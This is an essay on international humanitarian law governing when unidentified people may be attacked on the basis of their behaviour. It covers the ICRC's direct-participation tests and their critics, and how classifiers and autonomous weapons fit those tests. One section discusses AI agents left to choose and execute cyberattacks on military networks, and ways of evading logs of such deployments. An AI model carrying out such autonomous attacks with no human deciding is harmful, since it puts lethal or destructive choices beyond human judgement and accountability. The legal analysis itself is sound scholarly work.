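# Judging who may be attacked by what they do: behaviour-based targeting, its errors and its legal history

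## What makes a person a lawful target, and where does behaviour come in?

Behaviour-based targeting means using an unidentified person's behaviour to decide whether armed forces may lawfully attack them. Soldiers at checkpoints and analysts watching drone video make these judgements, and software increasingly makes parts of them. The judgements must comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how the parties to a conflict fight. Its basic rule for attacks is distinction, which requires the parties to tell civilians from fighters and to attack only fighters and military objects.

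IHL was slow to address civilians. When states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864, armies faced each other across clear front lines, and the concern was for wounded soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, recounts this history in the foreword to its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). The main treaty rules on distinction date from 1977, when states added two Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The first, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), covers international conflicts, which include wars between states and some wars of national liberation. Its article 48 requires the parties to distinguish "at all times" between civilians and combatants. Additional Protocol II covers non-international conflicts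 in which a state fights organised armed groups that hold some of its territory.

### Status and conduct

A person can become a lawful target by status or by conduct. Status means membership of the armed forces, which article 43 of Additional Protocol I defines as all organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to a party. Domestic law determines who belongs to a regular army, and formal enrolment in a uniformed unit shows it. According to the ICRC, members of regular forces are not civilians "regardless of their individual conduct" or their function, so in principle an enemy may attack an army pay clerk as well as a rifleman. Medical personnel and chaplains are an exception. Other members regain protection when they leave active duty for civilian life or become hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness.

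Article 50 of Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces, except inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian who takes a direct part remains a civilian and, as the Guide to Humanitarian Law explains, loses protection only while participating. The treaties do not define "direct part", but the ICRC uses three tests to interpret it, which concern the likely harm, its cause and its connection to the conflict.

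The conduct rule is the same in non-international conflicts, where Article 13(3) of Additional Protocol II repeats the formula almost word for word. The status rule is much less clear, because that Protocol does not define a civilian. A draft definition excluded members of the armed forces and of organised armed groups, but the diplomatic conference dropped it in a last-minute effort to simplify the text. It is therefore unclear whether a rebel fighter is a civilian. One reading treats him as a civilian who repeatedly takes a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC rejects that reading because it would make the entire armed forces of some parties to a conflict part of the civilian population. In its view, members of an organised armed group are a separate category, limited to people with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. An enemy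 may attack them for as long as they hold that role. A commentary in the ICRC's online casebook would instead define civilians by contrast with people who engage in acts of hostility.

None of this commentary binds states. Nils Melzer, the ICRC legal adviser who wrote the Guidance, drew on five meetings of 40 to 50 experts between 2003 and 2008. The text does not necessarily reflect the majority opinion among them. The Guidance remains a common starting point, and its account of membership matters here because it makes a person's status depend on what they do.

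### Fighters without uniforms

Even in international conflicts, an observable act, carrying a weapon openly, can partly substitute for wearing a uniform. Article 44(3) of Additional Protocol I obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, but the drafters accepted that some fighters cannot do so. Such a fighter keeps combatant status if he carries his arms openly during the engagement, and also beforehand while the adversary can see him deploying for it.

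Membership is harder to establish for armed groups in civil wars, which rarely enrol members formally and whose fighters do not consistently wear uniforms or carry identity cards. Ties to a group may come from choice, forced recruitment or clan. The ICRC therefore holds that membership must depend on a person's function in the group, not on "abstract affiliation, family ties" or other criteria prone to error and abuse. A uniform, a distinctive sign or certain weapons may show that function. Often there are no insignia, and an army has to judge by what people do. If there are no such visible signs, the ICRC allows it to rely on "conclusive behaviour", for example where a person has repeatedly joined in the fighting in circumstances that show a continuing role.

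When fighters farm by day and fight by night, civilians are more likely to be attacked by mistake, and soldiers are more likely to be attacked by people they cannot tell apart from civilians. The legal problem, according to the ICRC's casebook, is that if everyone who is not a combatant is a civilian, the enemy in many asymmetric conflicts consists entirely of civilians.

In practice, targeting by identity and targeting by behaviour overlap a good deal. Suppose intelligence officers know a man's name and that he belongs to a rebel movement. The movement may have political and humanitarian wings, and in the ICRC's view its recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless their function also includes direct participation in hostilities. A former fighter who has gone home is a civilian too. The officers still need evidence of the man's current role, and much of that evidence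 will concern his behaviour.

A uniform also has to be interpreted. Observers infer from its colour and cut that the wearer is enrolled in an army, but medics and surrendering soldiers wear the same uniform. Uniforms and behaviour are both proxies, meaning observable features that stand in for a legal fact nobody can observe directly. The uniform is usually the better proxy, because armies issue it partly to mark their members and because article 39 of Additional Protocol I forbids wearing the enemy's uniform during an attack. People who dig, drive or gather in groups are generally not trying to signal their legal status.

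### From sensor data to a legal category

Getting from an observation to a lawful attack takes a chain of inference. Suppose a drone's thermal camera picks up a man digging beside a road at night.

1. **Sensor data.** The camera records a warm shape against cooler ground, at a certain place and time, changing from frame to frame. Strictly speaking the recording contains no man, spade or hole, only varying intensities of heat.
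2. **Recognised action.** An analyst or a program labels the shape "person digging". The label adds a category learnt from earlier examples. It also brings in a tool and disturbed earth, which the camera may never have resolved.
3. **Inferred purpose or role.** Somebody concludes that the man is burying a bomb, or that he belongs to a cell that lays bombs. This adds an intention, an object in the hole and a future explosion. Support for it has to come from outside the images: convoys use the road, bombs have gone off there before, or surveillance has built up a record of the man's movements, contacts and habits (his "pattern of life").
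4. **Legal category.** A commander decides that the man is taking a direct part in hostilities. This adds a judgement about the conflict and about the law. A man who buries a bomb to kill a rival in a private feud commits a serious crime, but his act is not designed to help one party to the conflict against another, and so it falls outside the ICRC's definition.

A real case may enter the chain partway along, for instance when an informant reports the purpose before anyone has seen the act. The order is still useful because it shows how much of the conclusion comes from sources other than the sensor. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper updated in March 2026, gives an example in which the same recognised action leads to different legal answers. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps protection from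 attack, while one who steals them to aid the enemy loses it for the duration of the act, even though footage of the two thefts could be identical.

A better camera may show the spade, and perhaps what the man puts into the ground, but not on whose behalf he is acting. Maya Brehm of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, makes a similar point in the policy note *Targeting people* (2019). She argues that detecting a firearm, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures, height and location, would not be enough to make the person handling it a valid target. She thinks concepts such as direct participation require value judgements in concrete circumstances, and she doubts that anyone can encode them adequately.

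Uncertainty also accumulates at each step from label to purpose to legal judgement. Suppose the label "digging" is right in 90 per cent of cases, the inferred purpose is right in 90 per cent of those, and the legal judgement is right in 90 per cent of those. All three are then right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of cases, or about 73 per cent. An analyst who reports 90 per cent confidence in what a man is doing has therefore said little about whether anyone may lawfully attack him.

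### What the machines do

A behaviour classifier is software that assigns people to categories based on their observed actions, movements or communications. In the roadside case, its natural task is to recognise the action. Designers can also train it on labels such as "bomb-layer" or "fighter", in which case it combines recognising the action with inferring its purpose. The user receives a single label and cannot easily tell how much of it is based on what the camera recorded. A classifier passes its output to a person or another system and is not itself a weapon.

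A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve. The article *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) distinguishes systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. The first kind might pick out the digging from hours of video and leave an analyst to interpret it. The second would put the man on a list of targets, which presupposes a judgement about his purpose and suggests one about his legal category. The person who approves the strike still has to make the legal judgement, and how well they can do so depends on whether the system shows them the underlying evidence or only the recommendation.

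An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Under the ICRC's definition, its sensors detect things such as heat, movement or shape, and it applies force when the readings match a generalised "target profile". The technology need not involve AI; a landmine qualifies. Nobody considers the target's purpose or legal category at the moment of the strike. The ICRC holds that the person who activates the weapon must do this beforehand, for every strike it might carry out over the whole area and period of its operation. A weapon whose profile described men digging beside roads would, in effect, make that action sufficient grounds for attack. The ICRC gives surrender as an example of the difficulty. A soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to shoulder one may look much alike to sensors, although the law protects the first and allows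 an attack on the second.

The same classifier could be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. The difference is whether anyone examines the label before force is used. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, says that misidentification harms people directly in an autonomous weapon and indirectly in a decision-support system. Indirect harm can still be extensive if the people approving targets seldom disagree with the system.

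According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons other than mines against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. So for now, human analysts, supported by software, do most of the work of judging individual people by their behaviour. The ICRC reports growing military interest in using autonomous weapons against a wider range of targets and in more varied situations.

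### The case for judging by behaviour

There is a serious case for judging people by their behaviour. The law makes a civilian's loss of protection depend on conduct, and the ICRC makes membership of an armed group depend on function. An army that ignored conduct would have to fall back on cruder signs, such as a man's ethnicity, sex or home village. Article 2(1) of Additional Protocol II forbids applying its rules with any adverse distinction based on race, sex, language, religion, birth or similar criteria. People also have more control over their behaviour than over such traits. Someone who wants to stay out of the fighting can stay away from weapons but cannot change where he was born. Brehm, who opposes the autonomous targeting of people altogether, accepts a version of this point, since she finds distinctions based on sex or gender especially hard to justify compared with those based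 on insignia. Observation can also be more current than a list of names, and it is often the only way to notice that a fighter is surrendering.

These are good arguments for treating conduct as the legal ground for attack, but they apply to a behaviour classifier only to the extent that it measures the conduct in question. Article 51(3) concerns an individual's actual participation, whereas a classifier's score measures how closely some observations resemble earlier examples, and the choice of examples can reintroduce group characteristics. The ICRC's post on bias describes a system for finding temporary command centres that may register a peaceful gathering as enemy activity because its training data do not reflect local religious or cultural practices. Brehm reports a similar objection to signature strikes, which are attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern associated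 with fighters. Critics found that the categories behind these strikes weakened the protection of civilian men of "military age". A behavioural test avoids judging people by who they are only if the behaviours it counts do not stand in for age, sex or religion.

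## Which acts cost a civilian protection from attack?

For three decades after 1977, governments and courts explained "direct part in hostilities" mostly by giving examples. Michael Schmitt (2010), a law-of-war scholar and former US Air Force lawyer, collected many of them. The British military manual counts a civilian who mans an anti-aircraft gun as taking a direct part, but not one who drives a military transport vehicle. In its 2008 Strugar judgment, the appeals chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia included "transporting weapons in proximity to combat operations" among its examples of direct participation and "transporting arms and munitions" among its examples of indirect participation. Anyone watching a lorry full of rifles would therefore have to decide whether it was close enough to combat for the driver to be taking a direct part.

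### How the ICRC arrived at three tests

In 2003 the ICRC and the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, began looking for something better than lists. They held five expert meetings, in The Hague in June 2003 and October 2004, and in Geneva in October 2005, November 2006 and February 2008 (Melzer 2009, *The ICRC's Clarification Process on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*). According to Schmitt, the experts also began with examples. They quickly agreed that civilians who sabotage lines of communication take a direct part and that workers in canteens and munitions factories do not. They disagreed about a civilian driving an ammunition truck in a combat zone. Everyone accepted that the enemy could attack the truck. Some thought it could also attack the driver, even away from his truck. Others thought he kept full protection, so his death would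 count as incidental harm.

The disagreement showed that the group needed criteria, and its members considered several. Some experts favoured intent to harm the enemy, but soldiers may be unable to discern intent during combat. Distance from the front line meant little once weapons could strike from far away. Military control over the civilian did not work either, because some civilians fight on their own initiative. More experts supported asking how critical an act was to the direct application of violence, though this did not satisfy the whole group. These discussions led to the three tests, all of which an act must pass to count as direct participation.

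The experts never agreed on a complete text. Melzer's *Fifth Expert Meeting on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* records a closing argument about how to publish the Guidance. One group wanted the ICRC to state its own position and leave out the dissents, which the group thought more honest than implying a consensus that did not exist. Another group feared that readers would then regard the document as purely academic. The ICRC published the Guidance as its own view, with footnotes pointing to the main disagreements. The Guidance's authority depends on its reasoning and the ICRC's standing. According to the ICRC, only a competent court, or states acting collectively, can give a binding interpretation. The ICRC also warns that the examples in the Guidance are not absolute and cannot replace an assessment of the circumstances.

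### Threshold of harm

An act reaches the threshold of harm if it is likely to impair a party's military operations or capacity. An act with no military effect reaches it only if it is likely to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from direct attack. The act need not be violent. The ICRC includes clearing the enemy's mines, wiretapping its high command and guarding captured soldiers to prevent their own side from freeing them. The experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building so that she could tell the attackers where soldiers were sheltering inside. There is no minimum amount of military harm, so Schmitt, who says the issue is the nature of the harm, considers "threshold" an unfortunate word.

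In the ICRC's view, acts that harm civilians without causing death, injury or destruction belong to the hostilities only if they also have a military effect. Cutting off a town's water, deporting its inhabitants or putting up roadblocks may be serious and even unlawful, but does not qualify without such an effect. Schmitt sees no good reason for this limit and would include deportations that form part of a war strategy, and hostage-taking with an evident link to the fighting. The experts had argued about hostage-taking at length. In 2008 some pointed out that hostage-takers in Iraq and Afghanistan were trying to make foreign contingents withdraw, which would be a military effect. According to Melzer, others replied that a government can ignore the demand, so the hostage-taker does not directly cause the withdrawal.

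The harm need only be "likely". The organisers explained that soldiers do not have to wait for the harm to happen, and that "likely" does not mean near certainty. A civilian who shoots at a soldier and misses has still taken a direct part in hostilities.

Applying this test therefore means predicting an act's effects. A roadblock reaches the threshold if it stops an army column, but not if it only holds up food lorries. An observer who sees people dragging logs across a road also has to know who is due to use it.

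### Direct causation

Whole populations contribute to wars by growing food, paying taxes and making shells. To keep them from all becoming targets, the ICRC requires the act to bring about the harm "in one causal step". Civilians do not lose protection for activities that only build up or maintain a party's capacity to do harm.

Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities does not depend on how important their act is. An army may be unable to fight without food and weapons, but the people who supply them do not directly cause the harm it does. One of several lookouts at an ambush may be unnecessary and still takes a direct part. Closeness in time or space suggests that an act causes harm directly but does not prove it. A civilian who lays a mine directly causes the harm it does, even if it goes off days later, while one who cooks for troops during a battle causes harm only indirectly.

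Read literally, a requirement that an act cause harm in one causal step would exclude most of the people in a modern military operation. In the ICRC's example, a drone strike may involve operators, people who illuminate the target, aircrews who collect data, radio operators and a commander. Few of them cause any harm by their own act alone. The ICRC therefore also treats an act as meeting the causal requirement if it is an "integral part" of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that directly causes the harm.

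Melzer's *Fourth Expert Meeting on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* describes a long discussion in 2006 of the word "integral". Experts proposed replacing it with "key", "necessary", "supportive" or "constituent". The organisers kept "integral" to include everyone who is part of an operation, even in a minor role, and to exclude people who merely contribute to it. For example, a lookout posted where the enemy is very unlikely to pass is still part of the operation. Nobody at the meeting could name an act that would be classified differently without the word.

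The ICRC's example of loading bombs shows that the same physical act may or may not count as direct participation in hostilities, depending on the plan behind it. Civilians who load bombs onto an aircraft for an attack on military objectives in an area of hostilities are taking a direct part, even if the aircraft leaves the next day, the airfield is far from the fighting and the crew will choose the target only during the flight. Civilians who bring bombs from a factory to an airfield and load them onto an aircraft bound for another depot, for unspecified use later, are not taking a direct part.

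The organisers treated the ammunition driver in the same way. He takes a direct part if he supplies a firing position or accompanies an invading force to keep it supplied, but not if he takes the ammunition to a storehouse from which others will move it on. Similarly, the ICRC regards general instruction of recruits as indirect participation and training for a predetermined attack as direct.

### Belligerent nexus

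An act has a belligerent nexus if it is designed to cause the required harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another. Suppose a crowd of refugees blocks a road and an army column cannot get through. The crowd directly impairs a military operation, but its conduct is not designed to help either side, so the refugees keep their protection. If civilians block the same road to delay government troops while insurgents withdraw, they are taking a direct part in hostilities.

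The same test protects people who use force to defend themselves against looting, rape or murder by marauding soldiers. Otherwise, as the ICRC points out, an unlawful attack would turn its victims into lawful targets as soon as they fought back. The test also protects most rioters, because the main purpose of a riot is to express dissatisfaction with the authorities.

The ICRC uses "design" to mean the objective purpose of the act or operation, which does not depend on what each participant thinks. Hostile intent, a term from military rules of engagement, concerns a person's state of mind and is not part of the test. The experts agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine a civilian's subjective motives during military operations, and that motives therefore cannot be the basis for split-second targeting decisions.

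This makes the test more practical, but it is hard on people who have no choice. Civilians may lose protection even if an armed group forces them to take part, and so may children below the lawful recruitment age. In 2006 one expert recalled that fighters in the Vietnam War had forced civilians to carry ammunition several hundred miles through the jungle. The fighters fired the rounds as soon as the porters delivered them, then sent the porters back for more. Under the ICRC's approach, coercion alone would not protect these porters. Their protection would depend mainly on whether each delivery was an integral part of a particular operation.

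The ICRC makes exceptions for two extreme situations. In the first, a civilian is completely unaware of his role, such as a driver who does not know he is transporting a remote-controlled bomb. In the second, a civilian has completely lost physical freedom, such as someone whom fighters hold in front of them in close combat. The ICRC reasons that these people are not really performing an action, so they remain protected from direct attack. An attacker must also count them when weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

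In 2006 an expert asked how the organisers could distinguish the refugees from the other crowd without knowing what anyone was thinking. The organisers replied that the nexus is an "objectivized" intent. According to Melzer, the test is whether the act looked designed to support one party by harming another. The act is judged from the position of the person who has to react, with the information that person has.

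That is a workable answer, but it leaves some innocent people exposed to attack. Refugees who flee along the insurgents' line of retreat may look like a crowd covering it. The exception for the unwitting driver helps him only if the attacker knows or suspects that he is unwitting, and his truck, route and cargo could be identical to those of a willing bomber.

### Could a machine apply the three tests?

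Under the ICRC's approach, an act counts only if it meets three conditions. That logic would be easy to program, but determining whether an act meets the conditions is much harder, because it requires a forecast of the act's military effect, knowledge of the operation it belongs to and a judgement about its purpose. As with the man digging beside the road, most of this has to come from outside the images.

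People could supply the missing facts in advance for a narrow setting. If an army knew that aircraft left a certain airfield only on combat missions, it could treat all bomb-loading there as preparation for an attack. The legal work would then be to establish that fact and keep rechecking it, because the rule would become wrong once the airfield began sending bombs to depots. More generally, the ICRC says that whether a preparatory measure counts depends on many situational factors that "cannot be comprehensively described in abstract terms".

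### Schmitt's objections

Schmitt considers the three tests the most satisfactory part of the Guidance and better than ad hoc lists. He mainly objects that they exclude too many acts.

Schmitt would first count benefits to one party as well as harm to the other. Civilians who repair a bombed runway at a forward airfield, or build defences at a base that the enemy is certain to attack, mainly strengthen their own side. The military effect is obvious, but a specific harm to the enemy is difficult to trace. He would rely on the causation test to exclude remote contributions. He would also change the belligerent nexus test so that an act need only support one party *or* harm another. Otherwise, he argues, the test misses groups that oppose both sides, as some Shia militias did in Iraq.

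The organisers had already rejected that last proposal in 2006. They replied that people can attack a party to a conflict for their own criminal or political reasons, without joining the fight between the parties. Such violence is a matter for law enforcement unless it becomes intense enough to be a separate armed conflict. This position protects rioters and ordinary criminals from military attack, but leaves armies with only law enforcement powers against some heavily armed groups.

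Schmitt's criticism of "one causal step" seems to be his strongest point. He says that someone who gathers tactical intelligence on the battlefield is plainly taking a direct part, even though others may have to combine, analyse and distribute the information before it harms anyone. He would drop the phrase and ask only whether the act is integral to the operation, regardless of whether the operation involves a group or one person.

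Makers of improvised bombs are the hardest case. The ICRC holds that a person who assembles or stores one in a workshop does not cause the harm directly, unlike the person who plants or detonates it. Schmitt thinks few states would accept this. Insurgents plant bombs in secret, so an attack on the workshop may be the only chance to stop them. He distinguishes the bomb-maker, who works near the fighting on a device for almost immediate use, from a factory worker who makes shells without knowing where or when they will be used. The experts were divided, but Schmitt reports that nearly all those with military experience, or serving governments involved in combat, agreed with him.

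Melzer records arguments for both positions. One expert contrasted factory work with using a basement to build a device that explodes the next day on the road to Baghdad airport. Another objected that the law could not protect a state's arms workers better than civilians who make bombs for insurgents. The ICRC accepts that producing weapons can be direct participation when it is an integral part of a specific operation. The practical disagreement is over how specific the operation must be. For Schmitt, it is enough that an attack is almost certain to happen soon and nearby, even if nobody can say which attack it will be.

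The experts were just as sharply divided over voluntary human shields. The ICRC considers civilians to be taking a direct part in hostilities when they deliberately create a physical obstacle. The experts' example was a woman who hid two fighters behind her billowing robe while they shot at their enemy. In the ICRC's view, civilians who gather at a building to deter an air strike are not taking a direct part, because they cannot physically stop a bomb. Their presence may make the attack unlawful by raising the expected civilian deaths, but the ICRC regards that as a legal obstacle, which hinders the attacker only indirectly.

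Schmitt thinks this is backwards, because soldiers can carry protesters off a bridge, whereas enough volunteers at a military site could make it legally immune to attack. The other side replied in 2008 that people can shield a target like this only because the law protects them. If they lost that protection, an army could attack them instead of the target, and also on their way there and back. One argument compared the volunteers to a legal expert who publicly states that an attack would be unlawful. He also hopes to prevent the attack, but no one would call him a target. Several experts who agreed with Schmitt on the law accepted that soldiers often cannot tell volunteers from hostages, and said that soldiers should presume shields are involuntary when in doubt.

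Schmitt's version would be no easier to program than the ICRC's. It removes the need to count causal steps, but a machine would still have to judge whether an act is integral to an operation and how soon that operation will happen. His treatment of bomb-makers relies partly on the generalisation that people who make bombs near the fighting usually make them for prompt use. Software is good at applying such generalisations, but it could not determine whether one held for a particular workshop.

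### Did the ICRC exceed its mandate?

W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer, criticised a different part of the Guidance, its ninth section, where the ICRC argues that armed forces should use no more force than they need for a legitimate military purpose, even against a lawful target. His 2010 article is subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". Krebsbach's *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) cites the article for the rule that an enemy may attack a combatant at any time, wherever he is and whatever his duties.

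Critics at the 2008 meeting had questioned whether the section fell within the mandate. They said that it applied to soldiers as well as civilians and so went beyond direct participation, and that it mixed human rights law into IHL. Some warned that their governments were greatly concerned. The section's defenders answered that the experts did not represent governments, and that the consequences of losing protection were part of the subject. According to Melzer's record, the organisers denied inventing rules. They argued that the treaties do not specify how much force is permissible against a person who has lost protection, so the principles of military necessity and humanity have to determine it.

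This dispute also affects the three tests. Some experts had worried that the phrase "adversely affecting" military operations was so broad that it could be read as authorising the killing of civilians without any military need. The ICRC answered by referring them to the ninth section. Anyone who rejects that section, as Parks does, but keeps the threshold of harm has a very broad test without the restraint its drafters relied on. A classifier that reported only whether someone was "participating" would also lack that restraint.

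### Deciding case by case

Israel's Supreme Court took a less systematic approach in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, holding that the question must be decided case by case. For example, it counted people as taking a direct part in hostilities if they collect intelligence on the army, drive unlawful combatants to or from the fighting, or operate, supervise or service those combatants' weapons at any distance from the battlefield. The same applies to people who order such acts. People who sell the combatants food or medicine, give them money, offer general strategic analysis or distribute their propaganda take only an indirect part.

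Parts of the list are broader than the ICRC's approach. It includes a mechanic who services weapons far from the front, even if no one can identify the operation the weapons are for. The list also looks easier to program, but many entries describe roles and relationships that a sensor cannot detect. The court's rule on human shields is even less suitable for programming, because it covers those who act "of their own free will, out of support for the terrorist organization". The ICRC's experts thought soldiers could not determine that sort of motive.

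The United States has ratified neither of the 1977 Protocols, though it accepts the customary principle behind the rule. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* (2015) lists considerations to weigh, including how much harm an act causes, how closely it is connected to the hostilities, its purpose, its military significance and whether it is traditionally a military activity. Under the Manual, taking a direct part includes conduct that effectively and substantially contributes to an adversary's ability to "conduct or sustain combat operations". Krebsbach, a US Marine Corps lawyer, asks how broadly "sustain" can be read. He proposes looking at all the circumstances and asking whether a person does what one would ordinarily expect of a member of a state's armed forces, including its support troops.

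The US Navy's handbook, which Schmitt quotes, tells combatants in the field to make an "honest determination" based on a person's "behavior, location, attire, and other information available at the time". A machine could record behavior, location and attire, but "other information" is open-ended, and the answer depends on it in most of the examples above.

Neither American text assigns weights to its factors. A developer could estimate weights by training a model on commanders' past decisions, but the model would reproduce their mistakes along with their good judgement. It would also be hard to show that a particular result was legally wrong, because the standard balances factors and sets no fixed point at which protection ends. Under the ICRC's tests, a reviewer can at least ask which operation the act was part of, and reject the attack if nobody can say.

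### Launching an attack or building capacity?

Direct causation becomes harder to apply when software makes the decisions between a civilian's act and the harm. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) examines civilians who use AI for cyberattacks. The question could affect many people. The IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking force, reached about 300,000 subscribers on Telegram within weeks of the government's call for volunteers in February 2022.

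The paper compares three scenarios, assuming in each that there is enough harm and a belligerent nexus. In the first, a volunteer has a language model draft an attack script, edits it and launches it against Russian military infrastructure. In the second, an AI agent proposes each step of an attack and the volunteer approves it. Saito and colleagues find neither difficult, because a human makes the decisions that matter. In the third, the volunteer tells a group of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, then starts them and leaves them to run. Over hours or days, the agents choose the weak points, write the code and decide when to strike.

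Saito and colleagues argue that this last volunteer fails both versions of the causation test. Many decisions separate his act from the harm, so he does not cause it in a single step. A mine also explodes after its owner has left, but it carries out a choice he built into it, whereas the agents make new choices. In their view, the volunteer is also not an integral part of a coordinated operation, because no other humans take part and the details of the operation do not exist when he acts. He therefore counts as an indirect participant, like the financiers and weapons researchers. They think this result conflicts with the purpose of the rule, because he has sent a weapon against a chosen military target.

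The paper's reading is open to challenge. The ICRC lists computer network attacks among the remote methods that can cause harm directly. It also counts loading bombs for an attack as direct participation even when the crew will select the target in flight, so not every detail has to be settled beforehand. A court could reasonably treat launching the agents as the attack itself. But in the bombing example a human crew makes the later decisions, and the ICRC never explained what a "causal step" is. The gap is real, though probably narrower than the paper claims.

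Its point about evidence holds on either reading. Saito and colleagues say that current methods of measurement cannot distinguish the last scenario from genuine capacity-building "on any observable axis". One civilian might improve a general-purpose hacking tool while another aims the same tool at a military network. Both work at a keyboard, and any effect depends on later events. The content of an instruction separates them, much as the aircraft's orders separated the two groups loading bombs.

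Saito and colleagues propose recording how much of an attack the human specified, on a five-level scale. At level 1, the instruction names the machine to attack, the method and the time. At level 5, it gives only an objective, such as disrupting the fuel distribution of a military logistics network. Companies that host AI agents could log the level of each deployment. The distinctions can be fine, since disrupting fuel distribution at one named military installation is level 4. They also concede that a hacktivist can run the software on his own computer, where no company keeps a log, or disguise a broad instruction by splitting it across several requests. An army watching him from outside would still see only that he was using a computer.

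## When does loss of protection begin and end?

Suppose an analyst watches a man bury a bomb beside a road on Monday night and correctly identifies both the act and the side he is helping. When an aircraft becomes available on Tuesday afternoon, the man is weeding a field. Under article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, he loses his protection only "for such time" as he takes a direct part in hostilities, so whether the crew may attack him depends on how long that time lasts. *Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe’er and Vera, 2025) compares narrow and broad readings of the phrase and finds that, for someone who plants a bomb, the choice between them can extend the period in which the enemy may attack him from hours to weeks.

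### From preparation to return

The ICRC counts some of what a person does before and after a hostile act as direct participation. Preparation counts if it is military in nature and so closely tied to a specific hostile act that it forms an integral part of it. Positioning weapons or gathering intelligence for a particular attack would almost certainly qualify, but buying, smuggling or hiding weapons usually would not.

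Deployment begins once the person physically sets out to carry out a specific operation. The return ends once he has physically separated from the operation, for example by hiding his weapon and going back to other activities. Until then his return is a military withdrawal, which is different from surrender. Someone who attacks a computer network from his bedroom doesn't travel to the operation, so he loses protection only while he carries out the attack and the preparations integral to it.

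These boundaries depend on facts that are hard to see. A man who leaves his house with a sack has begun a deployment if it holds a bomb to attack a convoy that night, but not if it holds food. At the ICRC's expert meetings, some participants wanted to count as preparation only steps that were recognisable and close to the fighting, such as loading a gun.

Bill Boothby, a Royal Air Force lawyer writing in a personal capacity, rejects that limit in *And for Such Time As* (2010). He argues that the character of an act makes it preparatory, whether or not the enemy can recognise it. He is probably right as a matter of definition, but observers may then be unable to tell that a person has lost protection, or may think he has lost it when he has not.

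Boothby would also have loss of protection begin earlier and end later than the ICRC would. He counts as preparation "any action carried out with a view to combat", a phrase from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocols. Travelling somewhere to prepare counts too, although preparing to prepare does not. The return counts until the journey is over. The two approaches differ most over hidden weapons. For the ICRC, hiding a rifle can mark the end of an operation, while Boothby sees it as a step towards the next one. On his view, a persistent fighter who keeps a cleaned rifle under the floorboards is taking a direct part in hostilities for as long as it is there. Even if software could detect perfectly that someone had hidden a rifle, a person would still have to decide which view to apply.

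### The revolving door

Critics call the ICRC's approach a "revolving door", because a civilian loses protection with each hostile act and regains it afterwards. The ICRC accepts the name and calls the door "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. It argues that a civilian's behaviour depends on constantly changing circumstances, so even repeated participation, willingly or under pressure, does not reliably predict that he will take part again. Between acts, the army may still use force against him under the standards of law enforcement or in self-defence. The ICRC concedes that restoring protection between acts makes it harder to respond to civilians who fight, but considers it necessary to prevent mistaken and arbitrary attacks.

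Objections to part-time fighters are much older than the Protocols. Francis Lieber, who wrote a code for the Union armies in the American Civil War, denied prisoner-of-war rights to men who fought with "intermitting returns to their homes" and wanted them treated like highway robbers. Kenneth Watkin, Canada's Judge Advocate General (its senior military lawyer) when the Guidance appeared, compared the revolving door to a carnival shooting gallery in which soldiers must wait for an opponent to pop out. Boothby adds that an enemy may attack a regular soldier, even a cook, at any time, whereas a civilian who fights every week is protected between fights.

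Boothby proposes separating isolated acts from persistent ones. Someone who acts once would regain protection when the act, including preparation and return, is over, while someone who acts repeatedly would remain unprotected between acts until he stops. Boothby says experience shows that such a person will probably spend the intervals checking equipment and refining plans for the next attack. The United States takes a similar view of people engaged in "a pattern" of direct participation. Israel's Supreme Court came close to this view in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, which treated short rests within a chain of hostile acts as part of the chain.

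The two sides make opposite claims about how people behave, and data could in principle show who is right for a given conflict. Good predictions would weaken the ICRC's stated reason for the revolving door. But the text would still be an obstacle to treating someone as continuously targetable, since a man who will probably plant a bomb on Friday is not obviously "taking part" on Thursday. Boothby answers that "participate" can ordinarily mean a sequence of activity as well as a single event. That is a fair reading, but it leaves open how many acts make a sequence and how long a gap can be. Hathaway and colleagues point out that the decision to treat someone as continuously targetable comes at the start of what may or may not become a pattern.

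### Membership through function

Under the ICRC's approach, civilians regain protection each time they stop taking a direct part in hostilities, which is known as the "revolving door". The ICRC does not extend this to members of organised armed groups, because it would give them a large advantage over soldiers, who can be attacked at any time, and encourage them to farm by day and fight by night. People with a continuous combat function can therefore be attacked between operations, including at home.

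Someone who only prepares or commands hostile acts can have a continuous combat function. "Continuous" refers to the person's place in the group, so he need not fight often. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight for it may have the function before his first attack. Gaggioli (2018), in *Targeting Individuals Belonging to an Armed Group*, applies this to a person trained and hired for a single suicide bombing. But someone who completes basic training and returns to civilian life is like a reservist, and remains a civilian until the group calls him up.

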